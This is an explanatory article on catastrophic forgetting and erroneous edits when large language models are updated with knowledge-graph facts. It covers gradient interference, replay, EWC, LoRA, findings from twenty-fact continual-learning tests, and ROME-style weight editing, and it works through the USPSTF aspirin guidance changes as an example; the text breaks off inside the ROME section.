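# Catastrophic forgetting and erroneous edits when updating large language models with knowledge graph facts

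## What does it mean to put a knowledge graph fact into a language model?

A large language model is a program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. Its information about the world is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations. Examples include Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, and SNOMED CT, a terminology for clinical records. Editors continually correct such graphs, but a language model's answers still reflect its last training run. To keep the model up to date, developers have to transfer facts to it from the graph.

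Training a language model on a new fact can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skill. An update can also be an erroneous edit, which makes the model produce false statements about the target fact or another one. In medicine, where recommendations change every few years, either problem could affect a patient's care. Researchers have run most of their experiments on open models, which anyone can download, with between 2 and 31 billion parameters (weights). The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

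### Where a model keeps its facts

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers pass information between the words of a text. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, then process each position in the text separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) reported that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed a way to interpret what those layers do.

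Inside the model, a position in the text is a list of numbers, a vector x. The feed-forward layer compares x with thousands of stored vectors called keys. Each key k has a partner, its value v. Leaving constant terms aside, the layer computes

FF(x) = m₁(x)·v₁ + m₂(x)·v₂ + …, where mᵢ(x) = f(x · kᵢ).

The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches key i. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the function f turns negative matches into zero, and the result mᵢ(x) sets how much value vᵢ contributes to the output. One key in that model responded to phrases about military bases, another to passages about television shows. In the upper layers, the values favoured words that fit the context. A value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate. The model was small, with 16 layers, and was trained on Wikipedia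 text, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this interpretation and starts from the same formula.

According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), features, the meaningful patterns in a model's activity, rarely line up with single neurons (the individual units of a layer). If they did, a fact could be stored in a single weight. The paper sketches such a case, in which one neuron stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for "in San Francisco", and one large weight between them records where the bridge is. Correcting the fact would then mean changing only that weight.

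Geva and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Their human annotators found an average of 3.6 distinct patterns per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any value that contributed to it. Recall is therefore a sum of hundreds of small contributions. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) reports the same sharing in Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer and larger open model. It maps the neurons in one layer and finds few that serve only one abstract idea, one topic or one language. The study concerns ideas and topics, so it is only indirect evidence about individual facts.

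There is a theoretical reason to expect the overlap. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can represent and recover may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from the observation that language models store facts in their feed-forward layers at the best rate information theory allows.

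Suppose an engineer tries to correct a fact by shifting one value vᵢ by an amount d. The layer's output changes by mᵢ(x)·d for every input x that activates the pair, whatever that input is about. If a typical input activates 10% to 50% of the pairs, the average pair is active on roughly that share of inputs.

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums involving the number one, and then on 17 sums involving two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. They called this catastrophic interference, also known as catastrophic forgetting. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff reported that networks built to imitate human recognition memory lost even well-learned items in the same way. The underlying tension is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Adding an entry to a knowledge graph,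 which is roughly a lookup table, leaves the old entries intact, but the graph cannot generalize to cases it lacks. Neural networks can generalize, at the risk that new learning will disturb what they already hold.

### From triple to question

A triple is one fact in a knowledge graph, written (subject, relation, object), such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). Language models usually learn from running text, so the triple has to be put into words. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, automated this for Wikidata. Their program compares two snapshots of the database and separates the triples that changed from those that didn't. A language model then turns the subject and relation of each changed triple into a question, with the object as the answer, for example "What is the capital of Norway?" and "Oslo". Snapshots from February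 to July 2024 yielded 506,035 such pairs. The changed triples include facts that are merely new to Wikidata, which may explain why one question asks about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century.

In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) wrote templates by hand to turn SNOMED CT facts into text. For example, the relation "finding site" links a disorder to the part of the body where it occurs. Its template produces an unfinished sentence for the edit ("The finding site of … is"), a plain question, and a rephrased question for testing. A template's wording can change a fact's meaning. The rephrased question for "causative agent" asks which pathogen causes the disorder, but SNOMED CT also uses that relation for chemicals and physical forces, such as the chemical that causes a burn.

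A more serious difficulty is that one subject and relation often have several correct objects. Hypertension, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. A test that accepts only one object will mark a model wrong for naming another correct one. Thede and colleagues excluded all such cases to avoid ambiguity. Yi and colleagues kept them and found that they make up 90.4% of rare medical triples, defined as those whose subject and object appear together in fewer than ten documents in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. A high score on Wikidata questions that exclude these cases is therefore easier to achieve than one on clinical questions.

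### Three routes for an update

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the new examples by gradient descent. A program measures the error in the model's answer, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. Plain fine-tuning has no step that protects the model's existing abilities, and *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists the risk of losing existing knowledge among its main drawbacks.

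Weight editing is more selective. Methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate a change to a few feed-forward layers that should replace one object with another for a given subject and relation. Wang and colleagues write such an edit as (s, r, o → o*). Garcia and colleagues went further in a proof of concept and replaced an entire feed-forward layer.

A developer can also store the new fact outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. In retrieval, a program looks up stored text or triples when a question arrives and adds them to the model's prompt. SERAC, an older system that Wang and colleagues describe, keeps a cache of edits and uses a classifier to predict whether a question falls under one of them. If it does, a separate model supplies the answer. "Knowledge editing" is the wider term for changing what a model says about chosen facts without retraining it, and it covers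 both weight editing and systems like SERAC.

Wang and colleagues do not count retrieval from a document store as a real update, because it leaves the knowledge inside the model unchanged. Retrieval does leave the weights unchanged, but for a doctor who wants a current answer, that matters only when the lookup misses the right text or the model doesn't use it.

### How researchers score an update

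Four measures recur throughout the literature. Wang and colleagues, who call reliability "accuracy" and generalization "generality", illustrate them with an edit that replaces Donald Trump with Joe Biden as president of the United States. (The edit has itself been false since January 2025.)

| Measure | What it tests | Example question | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The prompt used for the edit | Who is the president of the USA? | The new name |
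| Generalization | A rephrased prompt | Who is the leader of the USA? | The new name |
| Locality | An unrelated question | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | The same answer as before |
| Portability | A question that needs reasoning from the new fact | Which party does the current US president belong to? | The new president's party |

Thede and colleagues build their reasoning questions by chaining triples. For example, they combine (podcast, named after, iPod) and (iPod, manufacturer, Apple) to ask who makes the product that gave the podcast its name, without mentioning the iPod. Only about 3.9% of their changed triples could be chained this way, so the portability tests cover far fewer facts than the reliability tests.

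Reliability, generalization and portability are each the share of questions on which the edited model gives the target answer. Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one, so a wrong answer counts as a success if it stays wrong and as a failure if the edit happens to correct it. Collateral corruption covers only cases where the model's answer about a fact that should have stayed the same goes from correct to incorrect. Researchers cannot ask every unrelated question, so the locality score depends on which ones they pick. Thede and colleagues pick a near neighbour for each edit, similar in subject and relation but with a different object, which should be a harder test than a random question.

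An editing method can score well on one measure and poorly on another. On rare SNOMED CT facts, Yi and colleagues found that ROME produced the new answer for 98% of edit prompts but only 68% of rephrased ones, and left 84% of unrelated answers unchanged. Fine-tuning a single layer left 97% unchanged, largely because it had so little effect overall, producing the new answer for only 33% of edit prompts. Those models date from before 2025 and the scores are out of date, but a paper that reports only one of these measures still provides very little information about how well a method works.

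### A worked example: daily aspirin

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel that grades preventive care for people without symptoms. USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) recommended that people aged 50 to 59 start daily low-dose aspirin if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%, they had no increased risk of bleeding, they were likely to live another ten years, and they were willing to take the drug for that long.

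USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) replaced that advice. In the pooled trials behind it, low-dose aspirin cut the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by 12% and raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%, and the absolute number of bleeds rises with age. The 2022 advice still appears to be current. The task force has not marked it as out of date, and AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) does not list aspirin among the recommendations for the first day of the task force's November 2026 meeting.

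Somebody in a hurry might write the change as two triples:

- Old: (starting daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, USPSTF advice, recommended)
- New: (starting daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, USPSTF advice, not recommended)

Here is what the task force actually advised for people with a ten-year risk of 10% or more:

| Age | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Evidence insufficient | Individual decision |
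| 50–59 | Start | Individual decision |
| 60–69 | Individual decision | Do not start |
| 70 and over | Evidence insufficient | Do not start |

No row changes from "start" to "do not start", so the two triples describe a reversal that the task force did not make for any age group. They also leave out the bleeding condition, the restriction to people without known cardiovascular disease, and the difference between starting aspirin and continuing it (the task force tells people already on aspirin not to stop without consulting a clinician). Even the short public announcement, USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2022), includes both age bands, though it replaces the 10% threshold with "higher risk".

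A careful editor can save the conditions by giving each piece of advice its own entity and attaching several triples to it:

- (advice A, action, start daily low-dose aspirin)
- (advice A, minimum age, 40)
- (advice A, maximum age, 59)
- (advice A, minimum ten-year risk, 10%)
- (advice A, verdict, individual decision)

The graph is now accurate on age and risk. But a model that learns these as five separate facts has to recombine them whenever a patient's age and risk come up, which is the kind of reasoning that tests of portability measure.

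### Five ways to fail

The model may not properly learn the new fact. When asked about a 65-year-old, it then repeats the 2016 advice, or gives the 2022 advice only if the question copies the wording of the edit. Reliability and generalization scores detect these failures.

A model may learn a fact without applying its consequences. The ripple effect of an edit is the set of changes to other facts that logically follow from it, which the model should also make. For example, a model might correctly state that people over 60 should not start aspirin and still include it in a prevention plan for a healthy woman of 66.

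An edit can also corrupt unrelated facts. Doctors widely use aspirin for patients who have already had a heart attack, and the 2022 advice does not apply to them. If the edited model began advising those patients against aspirin, that would be collateral corruption. A locality test would catch this error only if it included a question about them.

The model may also get worse at general skills, such as writing coherently or doing the arithmetic needed to calculate a dose. None of the four measures covers this, and researchers test for it with separate benchmarks.

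The source triple may also be wrong, or leave out conditions that the fact depends on. A model could answer "not recommended" to the edit prompt and every rephrasing of it, draw the matching conclusions, and leave everything else unchanged. It would score perfectly on all four measures, but it would also answer "not recommended" when asked whether a 55-year-old at high risk should start aspirin. The task force did not advise against this in either 2016 or 2022.

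## Why does training on new facts make a model lose old ones?

A model stores different facts in shared weights, so each step of fine-tuning on a new fact also raises or lowers the error on old ones. A short calculation shows by how much.

### Interference in a model with two weights

The loss on an example is a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a language model it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The gradient, g, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent on a new example subtracts η·g_new from the weights, where η, the learning rate, is a small number. If the step is small enough, the loss on any old example changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

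change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up. Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_new = (3, 4), g_old = (−4, −2) and η = 0.01. The step changes the weights by −0.03 and −0.04, with these effects:

- New loss: −0.01 × (3×3 + 4×4) = −0.25
- Old loss: −0.01 × (−4×3 − 2×4) = +0.20

The model is now better on the new fact and worse on the old one. If it gave the old answer a probability of 60% before the step, it now gives it about 49%.

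Learning one example makes a model worse at another when the dot product of their loss gradients is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls this interference. When the dot product is positive, learning one example improves the other, which the paper calls transfer. Both effects are symmetrical and depend on shared weights.

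Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether the formula predicts which answers a real language model loses. They gave multiple-choice questions to five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained each model on the questions it got wrong, and retested it on the ones it had got right. Among the questions with negative dot products, they compared the most negative third with the third nearest zero. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 46% of its right answers in the most negative third and 1.2% in the third nearest zero. The gap was clear in 19 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on MedQA, which lost 12.6% in the most negative third and 11.1% in the third nearest zero.

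The formula describes only one small step. Over a whole training run, the gradients change as the weights move, and the order-η² terms that the formula leaves out add up. Those terms matter most for a fact that the model already answers almost perfectly. The loss on such a fact is near its minimum, so g_old is close to zero and the formula predicts hardly any change, however much damage a long run does.

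### Classic remedies and their costs

Replay mixes stored old examples into the training on new ones. In the two-weight model, training on both examples at once means following the sum of their gradients, (−1, 2). To first order, the old loss stays the same and the new loss falls by 0.05 instead of 0.25, so the model keeps the old fact but learns the new one a fifth as fast.

Replay also requires storing old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the store has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Riemer and colleagues kept it small by sampling, so that every example seen so far had the same chance of being in it. A more basic obstacle with language models is that most developers of open models publish the weights without the training text. A knowledge graph can replace part of that text, because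 it still holds the unchanged triples and a program can turn them into questions for replay. Someone still has to decide whether to replay popular facts or obscure ones, and the graph cannot supply the grammar, arithmetic and reasoning that the model learned from ordinary text.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which replaces the stored examples with a penalty:

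L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θᵢ* is its value before the update. Fᵢ measures how important that weight is to the old task, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge overall. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on the important weights. If λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss when Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.0005 when Fᵢ is 0.1.

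The importance Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which is calculated from gradients on the old task. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old loss, so EWC addresses the damage that the first-order formula leaves out. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games. The network never learned to play more than one game with plain gradient descent, but it learned several with EWC.

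The cost is two extra numbers for every weight (its old value and its importance), plus slower learning wherever an important weight needs to move. The benefit is also smaller for facts in language models than it was for games. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on MedQA with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.1% | 46.5% |
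| EWC | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| Collaborative Parameter Learning | 27.4% | 0.0% |

On a set of school science questions, EWC lost more right answers than plain fine-tuning did (17.2% against 9.3%).

Orthogonal gradient descent removes from the new gradient any part that lies along a stored old gradient. In the two-weight example, this happens to give the same step as replay, (−1, 2). Yang and colleagues' method, Collaborative Parameter Learning, freezes each weight whose own contribution to the dot product is negative. Both contributions in the example are negative (−12 and −8), so both weights would be frozen and the model would learn nothing. In the real models, between about a quarter and a half of the weights had positive contributions and could still change.

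Yang and colleagues measured the near-zero losses in the table on the same questions that their method used to decide which weights to freeze. When they gave the method only some of those questions, it still reduced forgetting by 59% to 82% compared with plain fine-tuning. A developer would always have only some of the relevant questions, because nobody can list everything a language model knows.

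Orthogonal gradient descent can also need a lot of memory. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* that it stores many past gradients, each with one number per weight. At four bytes per number, a single gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 GB, and a hundred take 2.8 TB. The method can also make a model worse at learning new tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained a small image network on five digit-recognition tasks in turn, orthogonal gradient descent ended with 99.9% accuracy on the first task and 42.7% on the last, compared with 67.4% and 91.0% for plain gradient descent.

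LoRA restricts the form of the weight update. In the notation of *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), a layer's new weights are W = W₀ + BA, where W₀ holds the original weights and B and A are small added matrices. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input h, the update changes the layer's output by BAh. This change is zero if h is orthogonal to all 16 rows of A, but the update affects all other inputs, including any about old facts.

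Biderman, Portes and colleagues measured the trade-off between learning and forgetting in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), using Llama-2-7B, now an old model. After training on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python code, the best LoRA model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. But the LoRA model solved fewer programming problems than the fully fine-tuned model, 22.4% against 26.3%. After training on mathematics, LoRA models with a high rank forgot almost as much as fully fine-tuned ones.

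*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new data equally well, so it doesn't forget less simply because it learns less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA can forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reported that plain LoRA still caused a substantial drop in earlier abilities, and that adding a penalty similar to EWC recovered roughly 4 percentage points.

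### Training on facts the model does not know

These remedies treat all new examples alike. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether it matters if the model already knows the facts in its training data. They turned Wikidata triples into questions and asked Google's PaLM 2-S each one many times, with varied prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

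The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, most of the unknown facts were still unlearned and had done little harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and become less accurate on other questions. The drop was clearest when the training set contained only unknown facts. On test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

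Accuracy fell linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts. It also fell on relations that were absent from the training data, so learning where places are could make the model answer wrongly about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning a general tendency to give answers that its earlier training did not support.

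They tested a remedy that fits this explanation. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% throughout training, whereas with the real answers it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. However, the model trained this way answered fewer than 60% of the questions and did not learn the new facts, so the remedy is useful for making an assistant cautious but not for updating its knowledge.

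The experiment tested only PaLM 2-S, a model from 2023. Later work supports a more specific explanation alongside the general habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the new answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned a new capital city might therefore name it in reply to questions about other countries.

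*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to "confident conflicts", which are words where the model gives one continuation a very high probability but the training text has another. Leaving those words out of training greatly reduced forgetting, and a method that gives them less weight worked on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The experiments tested skills such as mathematics. Corrections pose a further difficulty because, when a knowledge graph replaces an outdated triple, the model may well give the old object a very high probability, and the conflicting word is then the one it has to learn.

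### How far an update moves the model

An obvious way to judge the size of an update is to measure how much the weights changed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that changes in the model's answers predict forgetting better. They used the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, averaged over questions from the new task. For a single question it is

KL = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

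where p₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer y, p(y) is the trained model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers.

Suppose the original model gives an outdated answer a probability of 90% and the new answer 10%. If training reverses those figures, the divergence is 1.76. If training stops when the old answer is at 40% and the new one at 60%, the divergence is 0.55. The new answer is more likely than the old one in both cases, but the divergence is about three times as large after the full reversal. This is one reason to stop training as soon as the new answer becomes the more likely one.

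In a small image-recognition network, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure based on weight changes accounted for 58%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by another team, reports a weaker correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which would account for about 27% of the variation. In that study, more divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task should damage old knowledge.

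Shenfeld and colleagues mainly compared fine-tuning on supplied answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning reached the same performance on new tasks with much less forgetting. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, and reinforcement learning favours those the model was already fairly likely to produce. When the researchers fine-tuned a small network on answers chosen to be as close as possible to its existing ones, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

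The advantage probably doesn't carry over to facts. A question about a capital city has one correct answer, so there are no nearby alternatives to prefer. If the model never produces that answer, as with the unknown facts that Gekhman and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a rank-16 LoRA update and merged it into the weights before training on the next fact.

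One experiment compared two kinds of training data. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence over and over in two formats. Varied-example training used 24 different examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe. The test questions were new to the model. Some tested reliability and generalization by asking for the fact directly or in other words. Others tested portability by requiring the model to apply the fact or combine it with something else it had learned.

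Training on repeated statements and training on varied examples had different results even when the model was trained on only one fact. Lenient grading accepted answers that stated the fact without answering the question. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the model could often recite a fact that it couldn't use. Varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 points. The pattern also appeared in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and with full fine-tuning. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the harder questions.

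After training the models on all twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues asked them about the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. Varied examples greatly improved recall, but the model trained on them still missed more than half of the questions.

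Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the output of another (the teacher), did not do as well as ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. Here the teacher was the same model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student had to match it without seeing the fact. When the student trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, accuracy on earlier facts ended at 13%. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied word-by-word probabilities for them, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on which version of the KL divergence the training minimized. This improvement is in line with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues.

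O'Neill and colleagues also tried to reduce interference between successive updates with O-LoRA, which penalizes overlap between the rows of a new A matrix and those of earlier ones. The penalty cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). Accuracy on the questions that required applying or combining earlier facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, which is not a clear improvement. The updates were already nearly orthogonal without the penalty, so there was little overlap to remove. Orthogonal updates can still interfere, because a new update affects an old fact when that fact's inputs overlap with the new A matrix, and the penalty doesn't measure this overlap.

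### The later facts do the damage

Varied examples might protect a fact by storing it more firmly in the first place. To find out, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one original fact into the model, followed by ten others, and chose the type of training separately for each stage. They repeated this with 24 original facts and three random seeds. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact at the end:

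| Training of the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts from repeated to varied training raised retention of the original fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing how the model learned the original fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). A developer therefore cannot protect a fact just by training it well, because whether the model retains it depends on every later update, including those by people unaware of the fact.

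The size of the updates may explain part of this. When training repeats one sentence 24 times, the updates point in similar directions and add up. With 24 different examples, they partly cancel out, and O'Neill and colleagues confirm that repeated statements changed the weights more overall. They did not control for this difference, so varied examples may preserve old facts partly because they change the weights less. The practical advice for developers is the same either way, but to explain forgetting, it would help to compare repeated and varied training that change the model's answers by the same amount.

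### Erased or out of reach?

A model that no longer answers a question might have lost the fact, or might still hold it in a form that the question doesn't elicit. To look for remaining traces, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact. They rescaled the logarithm of that probability so that 0 was its value in the original model and 1 was its value just after training on the fact. With repeated statements, the final model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. The median score in those cases was still 0.69, so most of the original increase had survived.

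In those 54 cases, the model gave 327 wrong answers, and 225 of them contained material from a fact it had learned later. This fits the finding that new answers become more probable where they don't belong. The later facts seem to have crowded out the earlier ones when the model answered.

O'Neill and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Suhas Kotha and colleagues (2024) found that lost abilities came back when the prompt looked less like the new training data. Ali Holmov and colleagues (2026) studied facts replaced by weight editing and found that blocking fewer than 10% of the edited weights undid more than 70% of the edits.

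However, a raised probability for a sentence about Zorvathine may mean only that the model has become used to the name, or to sentences about imaginary substances, which the later training would reinforce. A stricter test would compare the probability of the true sentence with that of one that gives the wrong temperature. O'Neill and colleagues note that they tracked only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

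Some of the loss also comes from general damage to the model. After a model trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its accuracy on 100 unrelated tasks, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when O'Neill and colleagues put the learned facts back into the prompt, the same model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required applying or combining them, up from about 46% without them. The model could still use most of the facts when they were in the prompt, so general damage cannot account for the whole loss. The result doesn't show whether the missing facts were erased or merely hard to retrieve.

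Whether old facts are erased or only hard to reach matters to whoever maintains the model, though not to a doctor who gets a wrong answer. If they are only hard to reach, a little further training might restore the ones that should have stayed. But outdated facts, such as the 2016 advice on aspirin, could also remain in the model after being corrected.

All of these figures come from a small test. It used twenty facts, while Thede and colleagues collected half a million Wikidata changes, and the twenty-fact results come from a model with 4 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models forgot less, but they also say that nobody knows how forgetting behaves in the largest ones. The invented facts, such as a metal that melts in the cold, were unusually hard to absorb because most of them contradict common knowledge, and few real corrections are as strange.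 A developer could also train on a month of changes together instead of one at a time, so that the new facts act as replay for each other, but would still have to train on the next month's changes afterwards.

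## How do editing methods rewrite a single fact in the weights?

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on a new fact. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat one matrix inside a feed-forward layer as a memory, and solve an equation for the weight change that makes the matrix return the fact's new object. MEND, an older method, trains a second network to produce the weight change. The papers introducing these four methods date from 2021 to 2024 and report tests on models with at most 20 billion parameters.

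### A matrix as a memory

A feed-forward layer adds up its stored values in proportion to the match strengths m₁, m₂, and so on. If k is the list of those strengths and W is the matrix whose columns are the values, the output is

v = Wk

This is the formula from Geva and colleagues in shorter notation, but "key" has a different meaning here. They used it for one stored pattern, which was paired with one column of W. In the editing literature, a key is the whole list k that a particular text produces, so the key for "Space Needle" draws on many columns at once. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, this list typically has four times as many entries as the layer's input vector.

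Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They based it on this view of W, which they call a linear associative memory. The idea dates from 1972, and Wang and colleagues recount that an earlier team used it to edit image generators. Changing one entry in such a memory leaves the others intact if their keys are all at right angles to each other. Otherwise, the change affects other entries too.

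The smallest example has keys with two entries, so W has two columns. Suppose an old fact, which should stay the same, has the key (1, 0). Its answer is simply the first column of W. The fact that needs editing has the key (0.8, 0.6), so its answer is 0.8 times the first column plus 0.6 times the second. Call the required change in that answer r. An edit can add a·r to the first column and b·r to the second, and it succeeds if

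0.8a + 0.6b = 1

Many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, and each moves the old answer by a·r. The pair that changes the weights least, called the minimum-norm update, is a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. It moves the old answer by 0.80r, almost as much as it moves the edited answer. ROME and AlphaEdit use other pairs.

### Causal tracing

A model has dozens of feed-forward layers, and ROME changes only one. To find a suitable one, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, a program records every internal vector while the model predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model tends to lose the answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores one recorded vector, at one layer and one word, and lets the model carry on from there. The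 effect of that vector is

P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

The researchers traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. Adding noise to the subject's name cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name recovered much of that probability, with an average gain of 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. When they restored only the feed-forward layers' contribution at that position, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention layers. They had to restore ten layers at a time to get the feed-forward and attention gains, because restoring any one layer's contribution made hardly any difference.

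Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model process the subject's name and add stored information about it, which attention layers then carry to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any given fact. Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar. The last token of the subject's name was not always the decisive one. When GPT-2 XL retrieved the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than "Electric".

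### ROME: one fact in one layer

ROME first computes a key, k*, for the subject. It puts short random texts before the subject's name, records the key at the name's last token each time, and averages these keys.

GPT models process text from left to right, so the key cannot depend on words that come after the name. If a sentence begins with "Aspirin", the key is the same whether the rest is about preventing a first heart attack or a second. ROME therefore changes what the layer returns for aspirin in general, and later layers have to apply the new information only where it is relevant.

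The next step is to find a new value, v*. Gradient descent searches for a vector z that would make the model name the new object if the layer produced it. No weights change at this stage. The search minimizes

(1/N) Σⱼ −ln P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

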